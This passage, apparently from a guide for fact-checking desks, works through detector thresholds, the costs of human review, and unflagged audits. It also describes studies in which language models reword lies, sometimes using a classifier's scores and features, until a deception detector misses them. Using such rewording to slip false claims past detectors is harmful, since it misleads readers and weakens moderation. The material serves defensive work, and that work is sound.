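When a conformal method cannot rule out either label for a post, the desk can send the post to a person, though this isn't always the most efficient form of deferral. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compared several rules for software that checks face photos against an international standard and can ask for a new photo when unsure. A conformal method calibrated separately for each class had a false-positive rate of 3.9% and asked for new photos in 10.4% of cases. A simpler band, tuned on the same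 calibration data, had a false-positive rate of 1.5% and asked for new photos in 7.3% of cases. Face photos are very different from news claims, but a desk should at least try the simple band before adopting a conformal method for its guarantee.

### What rewording does to these rules

In the experiment on reworded stories, the scores of lies that began at 80% to 100% fell by 58.75 points on average when a language model reworded them. Their mean score was then roughly 21% to 41%, a range mostly below 40%, so a review band of 40% to 60% would miss many of them.

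The share of lies that ended up inside the band depends on the full distribution, so it can't be calculated from a mean. Pfründer and colleagues also report a median fall of 58.96 points. The scores of at least half of the lies fell by at least that much, and since none had started above 100%, at least half ended at about 41% or lower. The attackers stopped as soon as a score fell below 50%, so attackers who knew about the band could have continued until the score was below it.

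The cost rule does no better with these reworded lies, which score 0.21 to 0.41. After correction for a 2% share of deceptive posts, those scores mean a 0.5% to 1.4% probability of deception, lower than the 2% for a post picked at random. The rule would send the lies to a person only if a miss were judged 70 to 180 times as bad as a needless review. Even ordinary paraphrase lowered the lies' scores by 0.32 on average, to a mean between 0.48 and 0.68, which is below the 0.71 threshold.

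Calibration is based on past posts, so it fails when authors reword lies to change their scores. Suppose 1,000 posts score about 0.3, which the correction for how common deception is converts to 0.9%, and 9 of them are deceptive, as predicted. If authors then reword 100 lies so that they also score about 0.3, the group contains 109 deceptive posts out of 1,100, or 9.9%, but the corrected score is still 0.9%. The correction cannot fix this, because it assumes that deceptive posts get the same range of scores as before and only their number changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls it "immensely useful" that calibrated scores allow a new threshold when class balance or costs change, but rewording changes the scores that deceptive posts get.

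Conformal guarantees fail for a similar reason. An author who rewords a post until its score drops chooses its place in the order, so the places are no longer equally likely. The method may also fail to defer such a post. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) warns that when the data change, an item may get a single confident wrong label where the user might expect an abstention. A learned deferral rule trained only on unaltered posts has the same weakness, since a reworded lie can look like the truthful posts on which the software was usually right.

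If truthful authors keep writing as before, a 10% limit on false positives still holds even when adversarial rewording makes the detector miss far more deceptive texts. The desk should therefore say which error its guarantee covers.

Formal methods could give the desk a stronger guarantee against some kinds of rewording. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes techniques that prove no substitution from a declared set of words can change a classifier's verdict. This covers an author who swaps synonyms, but not one who attaches a genuine statistic to the wrong population. The survey recommends stating which kind of guarantee covers which component. A desk can also calibrate its conformal threshold on reworded lies, but the resulting guarantee applies only to attackers like the one in its test.

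### What the remedies cost in extra reviews

Suppose authors reword half of the desk's 200 deceptive posts. Of the reworded posts, 5 score between 0.6 and 0.8, 20 between 0.4 and 0.6, 50 between 0.2 and 0.4, and 25 below 0.2. These scores are invented, but their mean is about 0.3 to match the experiment. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector now flags 1,055 posts a day, only 75 of them deceptive. The table shows what each remedy would add.

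| Remedy | Extra posts to review each day | Extra deceptive posts among them | Reviews per extra deceptive post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the threshold to 0.4 | 1,505 | 35 | 43 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.2 | 4,505 | 95 | 47 |
| Add a second detector of another kind | 768 | 62 | 12 |
| Review the 500 posts with the widest reach | 447 | 6 | about 70 |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy and needs no new software. But it takes 43 reviews to find each extra deceptive post, which is more than a desk with a ratio of 20 should accept. Authors can also reword their posts until they score below the new threshold of 0.4.

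The row for the second detector assumes an evidence checker that runs alongside the first detector, catches half of the deceptive posts the first one missed, and flags 8% of the remaining truthful ones. A real checker might do much worse, since rewording can also disrupt its search for evidence, and both detectors may miss the same new topics. If it caught only a fifth of the missed posts, the number of reviews for each one caught would rise to 29. It would still need fewer reviews per catch than a threshold of 0.4 as long as it caught more than about 13% of the missed posts. These figures exclude the price of the software.

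Reviewing the posts with the widest reach can protect many readers even if it catches few lies, because six widely shared lies can mislead more people than a hundred that few people read. It looks inefficient in the table, which assumes that these posts are deceptive no more often than others. If the top 500 posts receive half of all views, reviewing them covers about half of the views that the missed lies would otherwise get. These reviews would barely improve the desk's recall, because its top claim counts posts. An editor who cares more about how many readers are misled should add a claim about views.

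The cost rule can account for reach by giving a post a lower threshold when missing it would do more harm. If missing a very widely read post does 2,000 times as much harm as a needless review, the threshold for that post is 0.05%. Almost any post scores above that, even a reworded lie, so the desk can ignore the score and review every post that widely read. The same reasoning applies to topics where a single false post can do serious harm, such as medicine doses or how to vote.

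The desk should reserve some places in the review queue for posts with wide reach or high potential harm, whatever their score. Ranking posts by reach multiplied by score is a much weaker safeguard, because a lie whose corrected probability falls from 15% to 1% after rewording would need 15 times as many readers to keep its place.

A post's reach is also hard to know in time to prioritize its review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from delaying a review as proportional to the views a post gets, which nobody knows in advance. Tonneau and colleagues used engagement in the first ten minutes instead. Opponents could avoid the review slots reserved for high-reach posts by spreading a claim across many small accounts, or fill those slots by buying engagement for harmless posts.

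The desk can also combine the remedies. A threshold of 0.4 plus the second detector would send reviewers about 3,190 posts a day, 155 of them deceptive. If reviewers confirm 90% of the deceptive posts, the system's recall is just under 70%, which narrowly misses the desk's target. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 without a second detector would meet the target, with 76.5% recall, but reviewers would have to read 5,560 posts a day.

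### Choosing and recording a threshold

1. Agree on the cost of a miss relative to a needless review, and record who agreed to it and why. Set separate ratios for posts with wide reach or high potential harm.
2. Estimate what share of the desk's own posts is deceptive, using flagged and unflagged posts. Record the sample size and the date.
3. Check calibration on the desk's posts, correct the scores, and calculate the threshold from the cost rule.
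4. Count how many posts a day exceed the threshold and how many the reviewers can read without hurrying. If they can't read them all, work out the implied cost ratio and ask the editor to accept it or provide more staff.
5. Measure recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold the desk will really use, on both original and reworded posts. If recall on reworded posts is too low for the top claim, add another route to review or weaken the claim.
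6. Reserve review time for the second detector's flags and for posts chosen by reach or harm. Recalculate the workload with these included.
7. Record the threshold on both the original and the corrected scale, along with the detector's version, the test results and the person who approved it. Restrict access to the exact value, since it would tell authors how far they need to lower a score.
8. State what will trigger a new calculation, such as a new detector, a change in staffing, a different share of deceptive posts or a successful new kind of rewording.

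The desk should keep the old entries when it changes the threshold. If it raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 and later to 0.8 because of staff shortages, the detector goes from catching 140 of the 200 deceptive posts in their original wording to catching only 80, even though each step may look small.

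## Organising the human review

The threshold determines which posts reach a reviewer. The reviewer's method then determines s, the share of flagged deceptive posts that are confirmed, and c, the share of false flags that are rejected. Organisations use "review" to mean either judging whether a post sounds deceptive or looking up whether its claim is true. The values assumed for the imaginary desk, s = 0.9 and c = 0.95, are plausible only when reviewers look up the claim.

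### Reading a post and checking its claim

A reviewer who reads only the post has the same evidence as a wording classifier, and people are poor at spotting lies from that alone. According to *Deception detection with machine learning*, a review of the field, the average person detects lies about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

If the desk's reviewers did no better than chance and confirmed half of their 2,512 daily flags, they would confirm 80 of the 160 deceptive posts and 1,176 of the 2,352 truthful ones. Only 6.4% of their "deceptive" verdicts would be correct, the same as the detector's own precision, and system recall would fall to 40%.

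Like an evidence checker, a reviewer who checks the claim relies on facts that rewording does not change, such as how many libraries Eastmere council closed. Among the reworded posts that still reach the queue, s should therefore not fall much.

The safety case for human review is still only an argument, because nobody seems to have tested yet whether rewording a false claim changes professional fact-checkers' verdicts. A fact-checking desk could test this fairly easily by sending the original claims to half of its reviewers and the reworded versions to the other half.

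The argument also fails in some conditions. Tracing a statistic to its source can take much longer than the five minutes the desk allows, and a reviewer with 60 flags still to check that afternoon will probably go back to judging posts by their wording. Sometimes there is no evidence to find, because the story broke an hour ago or because the post describes a private meeting. The reviewer should then mark the post "unresolved", and if it is deceptive, the desk should count it as one it failed to confirm. Planted evidence can also mislead even a careful reviewer.

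Vagueness is harder to deal with. An author could replace the Eastmere posts with this:

> Eastmere council has been shutting libraries to fund its new town hall.

The post gives no number to check. One closure makes it arguably accurate, although many readers will picture several. A reviewer who would have rated the original false might clear this version or rate it as missing context. The desk's rewording test would not reveal the problem, because testers discard any version that fact-checkers would rate differently from the original. The desk should count those discarded versions. It can also ask reviewers to write down what an ordinary reader would take the post to mean, then check that. Reviewers will sometimes write down different meanings, which makes verdicts less consistent.

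### When people and models judge the same stories

Kleinberg and colleagues measured how well people can tell true stories from invented ones by reading them, with and without rewording. They used the 505 stories held out of their classifiers' training data, 243 true and 262 invented. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI language model, rewrote each invented story to seem truthful to people, once without further guidance and once with advice drawn from research on how liars write. They left the true stories unchanged.

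In the first study, 981 people recruited online rated ten stories each. Some judged directly how truthful each story was. Others rated only how detailed it was, because earlier research suggested that people judge truthfulness better from this one cue than by weighing everything at once. About three people in each group rated each story, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

Direct judgement was no better than chance. The gap between the average ratings of true and invented stories, measured in standard deviations, was d = −0.07 (99% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.16). Rating detail alone did slightly better, with d = 0.30 (0.07 to 0.54) and an AUC of 0.58, but one earlier study of the same method had found an AUC of 0.97. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the true stories had lost detail because the events were up to six months old, while the invented ones were based on summaries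 of real events.

The rewriting removed even this small gain. Neither version left a significant difference in the detail ratings, and people who judged truthfulness directly rated the unguided rewrites as slightly more truthful than the true stories (d = −0.25).

The second study tested attacks aimed at one target. GPT-4o, a newer model, rewrote the invented stories in two ways. One version was for people who take detail as a sign of truth. The other was for a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, and for this version GPT-4o received the classifier's type, its score for each story and its most important features. Another 302 people rated the stories for detail.

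| Invented stories | People rating detail | Simple classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original (first study) | d = 0.30, AUC 0.58 | Accuracy 64%, recall 80% |
| Rewritten to convince people | d = −0.04, AUC 0.50 | Accuracy 63%, recall 77% |
| Rewritten to get past the classifier | d = 0.36, AUC 0.61 | Accuracy 51%, recall 55% |

Each rewrite reduced its target's performance to about chance and left the other's roughly unchanged. The rewrites seem to have kept the stories' meaning, since 244 other people judged that they followed from the summaries as realistically as the originals did.

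### Are the person and the model independent checks?

The second study suggests that people and models respond to different features of a text. This gives some support to the idea that each may catch what the other misses. An author who tailors a text to fool the detector may not make it any more likely to fool a human reader.

But it found that human raters gave very weak protection. Averaging several people's ratings produced an AUC of only 0.61, which is close to guessing, and on a working desk usually only one person reads each flag.

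The first study also shows that one rewrite can affect both readers and a classifier. The unguided version, written only to convince people, made readers rate lies as more truthful than true stories. It also cut the recall of the better classifier, a fine-tuned language model, from 80% to 65%. None of the research tested a rewrite aimed at both people and a classifier, though a determined author would presumably try one.

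People and models may fail on the same stories even if each resists attacks designed to fool the other. For example, a dull, plausible lie might get past both without any rewriting. The researchers report results only for groups of stories, but they would have had to compare errors story by story to find out whether people and models tend to fail on the same ones.

The experiment also differs from the fact-checking desk in that people and models each judged every story. On the desk, the classifier screens stories first, so a lie reworded to get past it would seldom reach a human reviewer who might have noticed it.

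The participants were members of the public who judged personal stories with no way to check them, so the study provides little evidence about fact-checkers who have access to sources. In a safety case, the desk can cite the study as a reason not to rely on reading for cues, but not as evidence that s stays at 0.9 under rewording. The desk has to measure s on reworded posts that its detector still flags.

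### What a machine's suggestion does to a reviewer

Kleinberg and colleagues tested people and models separately, but reviewers usually know that software has flagged a post and often see its score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23). Like d, g expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

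The outcome depended heavily on which was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
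| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who only reads is like the people judging hotel reviews, while one who checks sources is closer to those identifying birds. I think this is the best general reason to expect human review to help on a fact-checking desk. It is still an analogy, because in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and almost none of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work.

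Human review can make automated lie detection less accurate. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 true and false statements about people's plans and showed judges a model's verdict on them. The published version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), reports that accuracy fell to chance when the judges could overrule the model. When they could only adjust its judgement, they did no better than the model alone. A likely reason is truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are telling the truth.

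In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people did worse than a good model even when they saw its predictions. The model had an AUC of 0.90, but they reached only 0.76. With a poor model, whose AUC was 0.54, people reached 0.57. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* links the result to the social consequences of a false accusation, and notes that the task was hypothetical and offered no reward for accuracy. Fact-checkers who rate a claim false are not calling anyone a liar, so they should be less reluctant to accept the model's judgment. But any such reluctance lowers s, because reviewers clear posts that they should confirm.

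Automation bias instead lowers c, and the same desk can have both problems. A cautious reviewer may dismiss the tool's accusations against familiar newspapers but accept its verdicts on unfamiliar websites, and averaging the two would hide both errors.

### Effort, explanations and evidence

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how the design of a task changes what reviewers accept. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and these had four wrong figures and three right ones.

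Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others).

The same could easily happen at a fact-checking desk. A "deceptive" verdict normally needs sources, a written explanation and an editor's approval, while clearing a flag takes one click. Tired reviewers would then tend to clear flags, and s would fall even if the detector and the posts stayed the same.

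Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall than those with a favourable view of it. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though the sum was small and the chance of winning it was low. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by understanding the rules for what counted as a correct value. A post that uses a genuine statistic under the wrong definition contains the second kind of error.

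An explanation can make a suggestion more persuasive whether or not the suggestion is right. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to classify short news extracts as left, centre or right. Participants answered once on their own, then again after seeing a label and an explanation from GPT-4o. They changed 51 of 372 answers. The share changed was 7.5% with a one-sentence explanation and 19.9% with a three-point one. The researchers checked labels against the usual classification of the publisher.

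| GPT-4o's label | First answers that matched the publisher's | Final answers that matched the publisher's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the publisher's | 68% | 76% |
| Differed from the publisher's | 26% | 18% |

Confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases. The labels describe political leaning, which reasonable readers judge differently, so an answer that moved away from the publisher's label was not necessarily wrong. The two groups saw different labels for 8 of the 60 articles, but leaving those out did not change the main result. The rise in confidence is more troubling for a fact-checking desk, because a reviewer who feels surer after reading a fluent explanation has less reason to open the source.

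In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the task closest to the desk's. They gave 208 non-experts eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong by design. Participants had five minutes per claim to accept the verdict or ask for more research.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
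| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted correct verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People clearly distinguished good advice from bad, but they still accepted over a third of the wrong verdicts, even though the evidence was one click away. Explanations led fewer people to open all the evidence but didn't significantly change how often people accepted wrong advice, so the skipped reading did no measurable harm in this study.

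Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, whereas all but three of their own participants opened at least one document, probably partly because the documents were easy to access. Some participants also found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. An opponent could exploit this by planting evidence that contains statistics.

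In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Written explanations and retrieved passages both saved time compared with searching the whole document, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, and the complete document may be better for complex ones.

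None of these experiments measured how far professional fact-checkers rely on a tool. Beck, Kleinberg, Wang, Warren and their colleagues all recruited members of the public online. Vaccaro and colleagues included studies of doctors and found no significant difference between types of participant, which is a reason not to assume that professionals are immune. The seven professionals in the RealTiCheck study supplied verdicts to compare with the system's. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports interviews with professionals, who named evidence as the basis of their verdicts, though some also mentioned instinct. Interviews can show how fact-checkers think they work, but not how often their verdicts are right.

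### Rare lies and flooded queues

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with images, such as X-rays of luggage. After finding nothing in many cases, people start to look less carefully and to expect the next case to be harmless.

On the imaginary desk, about one flagged post in 16 is deceptive before any rewording, so a reviewer who reads 96 flagged posts a day sees about six deceptive ones. In the worst case, where authors reword every deceptive post, only 18 of 2,370 flagged posts would be deceptive, or one in 132, and most reviewers would see one a day or none. Rewording could therefore lower s as well as r, even if it made no individual post harder to check. If s fell from 0.9 to 0.7, reviewers would confirm about 13 deceptive posts a day instead of 16.

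Lowering the threshold to catch reworded posts has a similar side effect. In the example used to set thresholds, 12.5% of flagged posts that have not been reworded are deceptive at a threshold of 0.6, but only 3.4% are at 0.2. The extra reviews take time and may also make each review less careful.

It is unclear how strong the effect is in fact-checking. A person scanning an X-ray decides within seconds, while a fact-checker who opens a source for every claim has a definite question to answer. But after 50 harmless posts, the reviewer may stop opening the sources.

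Opponents can also add to the workload directly. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that came to light in 2024, sent newsrooms and fact-checkers fabricated stories and asked them to check them. Such requests use up staff time, and a published correction may bring a fake to readers who would otherwise never have seen it. Rewording truthful posts so that the detector flags them would similarly use up reviewers' time.

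Suppose a campaign uses 300 accounts to ask the desk to check the same invented story. At five minutes each, checking every request separately would take 25 hours, or about a day's work for three reviewers. If the desk groups requests by claim, it needs only one review. The campaign could respond with 60 different stories, which would take five hours even after grouping. The desk should still accept readers' requests, because they are one of the few ways to learn about posts the detector missed. It can give requests a fixed share of review time, check how far a story has spread before deciding to publish, and keep requests from displacing the highest-scoring flags. Some genuine requests will wait longer as a result.

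### Designing the review task

The desk should hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants who had already answered kept their answer 86% of the time. No comparison group saw the label first, so this is only indirect evidence that the order matters. Recording the reviewer's judgement both before and after seeing the score also lets the desk check how often the score changes a verdict and whether the change is for the better.

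Reviewers lose little information when the score is hidden, because more than nine in ten of the desk's flags are false alarms. But staff may dislike the rule. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people checking articles based on data, 13 preferred to let the AI start and make the final decision themselves. One of the 22 stopped using the tool after its first wrong verdict. The desk also has to shuffle the queue within each batch, because reviewers could otherwise infer a post's score from its position.

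The review screen should also ask "Is this claim true?" and not "Do you agree with the flag?" When Warren and colleagues first asked their test participants whether each claim was true, the participants concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question because they wanted to study the AI's influence, but a fact-checking desk wants the behaviour they saw first. Only three people took part in those first sessions, but asking the question this way takes no extra work.

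Reviewers should have to cite a source for every verdict, including a decision to clear a post. If only "deceptive" verdicts needed one, Beck and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would clear too many flagged posts. A link and one sentence would be enough for most clearances. At one extra minute each, the 2,250 posts the desk clears each day would take another 37.5 hours, or the time of nearly five reviewers. A less time-consuming rule would let reviewers mark a post as having no checkable claim, and a supervisor would check a sample of those posts. The tool should show passages from named sources before it shows any explanation of its own.

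A second reader is worthwhile for only some verdicts. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes professional fact-checkers revising their assessments together until they agree, and one fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* had repeated a check about seven times as a story went through new drafts. Neither source measures how many errors these practices remove, but the desk's own figures give a rough indication.

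| | One reader | Second reader for "deceptive" verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive posts confirmed | 144 | 130 |
| Truthful posts wrongly confirmed | 118 | 6 |
| Share of "deceptive" verdicts that are correct | 55% | 96% |
| System recall | 72% | 65% |
| Extra reading time per day | None | 22 hours |

The table is based on a second reader who is as good as the first, makes independent errors and can veto the verdict. Real readers will misjudge some of the same posts, so the gain would be smaller. Adding a second reader is still probably the most effective way to reduce false accusations. The veto lowers recall below the desk's target of 70%, so the readers should discuss a disagreement instead of treating it as a clearance. The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict until they have reached their own.

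Reading all the cleared posts twice would be a poor use of time, because it would take nearly 190 hours a day to find about 14 more deceptive posts, or 156 reviews for each one. The desk should reserve second readings for cleared posts where an error could do serious harm.

To check s and c, the desk can mix test items with known answers into the queue. These should include reworded lies and accurate posts that look suspicious. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Beck, Warren and their colleagues also planted errors in their experiments and counted how many people accepted them.

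Good test items are hard to make, because a reviewer who checks sources will find any published fact-check and get the answer without doing the work. The best candidates are claims that a colleague has just resolved but whose fact-checks have not yet been published. With 100 deceptive test items, of which reviewers confirm 90, the 95% confidence interval for s is about 83% to 94%. At five items a day, this takes 20 working days and a little over eight hours of reading. Staff should know that the desk uses test items, and the software has to remove them before publication.

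Limiting each reviewer's queue protects all the other measures. A limit of six hours a day on flags would cut each reviewer's load from 96 flags to 72, and the desk would need 35 reviewers instead of 26 to read every flag. If it can't hire them, some flags will go unread, and the desk should record them as unread, not as cleared. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time, so hurrying through the whole queue could be worse than reading part of it properly. The right limit depends on the claims, and the desk can look for it by comparing reviewers' results on test items early and late in a shift.

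Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the tool. Most of their work on this desk is overruling it, since a reviewer with c = 0.95 and 2,352 false flags has to reject 2,234 of them. Rewarding agreement with the detector would encourage reviewers to confirm false alarms. Kleinberg and Verschuere show the opposite risk, as people who overruled a model based on their own reading of a statement lost all the benefit of its correct judgements. To address both risks, the desk can let any reviewer overrule any score, in either direction, if they cite a source. If there is no source, the post stays unresolved and goes to a more senior colleague.

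## Finding what the detector missed and responding

To find out how many deceptive posts the detector lets pass, the desk has to check some of the posts that it didn't flag.

### Why the queue hides a fall in recall

If authors reword all 200 of the imaginary desk's daily deceptive posts, the detector flags 18 of them instead of 160. It would also flag 18 if there were only 22 or 23 deceptive posts a day and it still caught 80% of them. The two queues would be almost the same length, at about 2,370 and 2,410 flags, but 182 deceptive posts would stay in circulation in the first case and only 4 or 5 in the second. Nobody can tell these cases apart by studying the flags, because they differ only in the unflagged posts, which nobody has read.

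A shorter queue and fewer confirmed lies may mean that reworded lies are getting past the detector. A manager may instead conclude that a campaign has ended, or that published corrections have deterred the people behind it, and move reviewers to other work.

### The unflagged audit

In an unflagged audit, people check a random sample of the posts that the detector let pass. The imaginary desk could run one like this:

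1. Each day, list every post that the detector did not flag, including those that reached a reviewer by another route.
2. Have software pick 71 or 72 of them at random, which makes about 500 a week. Nobody may swap a difficult post for an easier one.
3. Pick a second, smaller sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views.
4. Mix both samples into the ordinary review queue, so that reviewers don't know which posts the detector passed.
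5. Check each claim against sources. A second reader checks every post that the first rates deceptive, and a random fifth of the others.
6. Count the deceptive posts in the random sample, and calculate their share, its confidence interval and the detector's recall. Report unresolved posts separately.

A European project led by Science Feedback, a French fact-checking organisation, used both sampling by views and double reading. Fact-checkers labelled 500 posts from each of six platforms in each of four countries (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, 2026). A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000, according to Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). This kind of sample estimates the share of views that go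 to deceptive posts, so the desk should keep it separate from the random sample, which estimates the share of posts that are deceptive.

Unlike these researchers, the desk can list all the posts it monitors. The researchers asked all six platforms for random samples, but only LinkedIn provided one, so they found many of their posts by searching for keywords. Their results depended heavily on their choice of keywords. For Slovak, the 95% interval for the share of misinformation ran from 6.5% to 8.8% when they considered only sampling error, but from 4.5% to 16.7% when they allowed for the choice of keywords. A desk that collects posts by keyword has a similar weakness, because a reworded post that avoids the keywords never enters the day's 10,000, and no audit of those posts will find it.

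### What 500 checks can show

Before rewording, 40 of the desk's 7,488 unflagged posts (0.53%) are deceptive. If authors reword every deceptive post, this rises to 182 of 7,630 (2.39%). A random sample of 500 unflagged posts therefore contains 2.7 deceptive posts on average before rewording and 11.9 after.

The count varies by chance from week to week, so the desk needs a rule for when to react. Suppose it raises an alarm at 7 or more. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, this threshold would give a false alarm in about 2% of weekly audits, or about once a year, and would catch the change about 95% of the time. A threshold of 5 or more would catch it 99% of the time but would give about seven false alarms a year.

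The audit also gives an estimate of recall. If it finds 3 deceptive posts in 500, the share is 0.6%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 1.7%. With 7,488 unflagged posts a day, the detector missed between 15 and 131 deceptive posts daily. It flagged 160 deceptive posts, so its recall is between 55% and 91%. If the audit finds 12 after rewording, the same calculation puts recall between 5% and 15%.

One week's sample can reveal a collapse in recall but is far too small to support a claim that recall is at least 78%. Four weeks with 11 deceptive posts in 2,000 would narrow the first interval to between 69% and 87%. The true intervals are somewhat wider because the desk also has to estimate how many flagged posts are deceptive, which it can do by correcting its verdicts for reviewers' error rates on test items.

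An alarm is less reliable if only some authors reword their posts or if auditors overlook lies:

| Situation | Deceptive posts found in 500, on average | Chance of an alarm at 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors reword every deceptive post | 11.9 | 95% |
| Authors reword half of them | 7.3 | 60% |
| Authors reword a quarter of them | 5.0 | 24% |
| Authors reword all of them, but auditors overlook 30% of lies | 8.4 | 73% |

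The desk can partly make up for this by combining two weeks of posts. An alarm set at 11 or more in 1,000 posts still goes off falsely about 2% of the time, and it catches rewording by half of the authors 87% of the time. However, it takes an extra week for anyone to notice the rewording.

Auditors do more damage when they wrongly rate truthful posts as deceptive. If they rated 95% of truthful posts correctly (c = 0.95), they would wrongly flag about 25 of the 500 posts. They would then report about 27 deceptive posts in a normal week instead of 3, and the alarm would sound constantly. Raising the alarm threshold to 39 would bring false alarms back to 2%, but the desk would then notice even complete rewording only 28% of the time.

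This is why every "deceptive" finding in the audit needs a second reader. Suppose both readers have s = 0.9 and c = 0.95, make independent errors, and must both judge a post deceptive for it to count. They would report an average of 3.4 deceptive posts before rewording and 10.9 after. An alarm set to sound at 8 or more would give a false alarm about 2% of the time and catch the change 85% of the time.

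Professional fact-checkers make errors that change such estimates. In the European project, junior fact-checkers labelled every post, and senior colleagues independently labelled a fifth of them. When Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected for the disagreements, the estimated share of misinformation rose from 17.5% to 19.7% for French, and fell from 3.5% to 1.5% for Spanish posts on Facebook. An error of two percentage points would matter much more to the desk, where normally only 0.53% of unflagged posts are deceptive.

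An alarm can also sound because deception has become more common. If the number of deceptive posts doubled and recall stayed the same, the sample would contain 5.4 deceptive posts on average, and the alarm would sound about 30% of the time. The desk can usually tell whether deception has increased or authors are rewording posts by checking its confirmed flags, which would double in the first case and fall in the second.

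At five minutes each, 500 checks take 42 hours a week, and the second readings add about ten. The imaginary desk already spends 209 hours a day on flags, so the audit would add less than 4% to its work. At a desk with three full-time reviewers, the audit would take more than 40% of their time, so that desk could check 200 posts a week instead. With accurate auditors, an alarm set at 4 would have the same false-alarm rate, about 2%, and would catch complete rewording 70% of the time.

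Software could reduce the work by removing posts that make no factual claim. The European researchers used a language model to help filter out entertainment and other irrelevant posts before the fact-checkers started. But if the filter wrongly drops a post, it won't be included in the audit's count, so someone should read a few of the dropped posts each week.

### Routes that bypass the detector

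An audit of 500 posts a week measures the problem but finds only a handful of the missed posts. If posts are completely reworded, the desk would need to find about 124 missed posts a day to meet its target.

Readers' tips are the most obvious source of missed posts. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research on tiplines, services where people send suspicious posts to fact-checkers. Different tiplines had few users in common, and new users kept sending content the organisations had not seen. Sharing tips with other fact-checking organisations should therefore bring in new posts, though the research doesn't show what proportion of a detector's misses readers would report. Reporters' own searches also help, and Meta's fact-checkers often rated stories missing from the company's automated list.

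Matching posts with earlier fact-checks can work very well on repeated claims. Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, tested a system of cooperating AI agents. One agent searches a database of 5,000 false headlines for the one closest to a new text, and a language model then decides whether the two match. With the main search model, the system caught between 95% and 99% of false headlines that had been turned into multiple-choice questions, translated passages and long articles. Without the database, the same language model recognised only 53% of false headlines, even when asked about them directly.

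However, every false headline in the test was already in the database, so the result measures only how well the system recognises old claims in a new form. The system also wrongly matched between 5% and 13% of true headlines with false ones. At those rates, it would add between 360 and 950 false alarms a day if the desk ran it on its 7,448 unflagged truthful posts. The real number may well be lower, because the true headlines also came from fact-checking sites and probably resembled the false ones more than ordinary posts do.

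An account's history can also help the desk find missed posts, since an author who rewords a post may still publish it from an account that has made false claims before. Science Feedback found that accounts on X that repeatedly post misinformation get about ten times as much engagement per post as credible accounts with a similar following, so regularly checking a few of them could protect many readers. But this finding doesn't show how many missed posts the desk would catch, and authors can open new accounts. The desk should use an account's history only to send posts to a reviewer, never to decide the verdict. The same applies to unusual patterns of spread, such as dozens of accounts making one claim in different words on the same morning.

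The desk can use its audit to measure what these routes add. Suppose an audit finds 12 deceptive posts that the detector missed, and 3 of them had already reached a reviewer through a tip or a search. These routes then catch about 25% of the posts the detector misses, though the interval runs from 9% to 53%. Several months of audits would give a useful figure for t, the share of missed posts that the desk recovers.

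### Training on reworded examples

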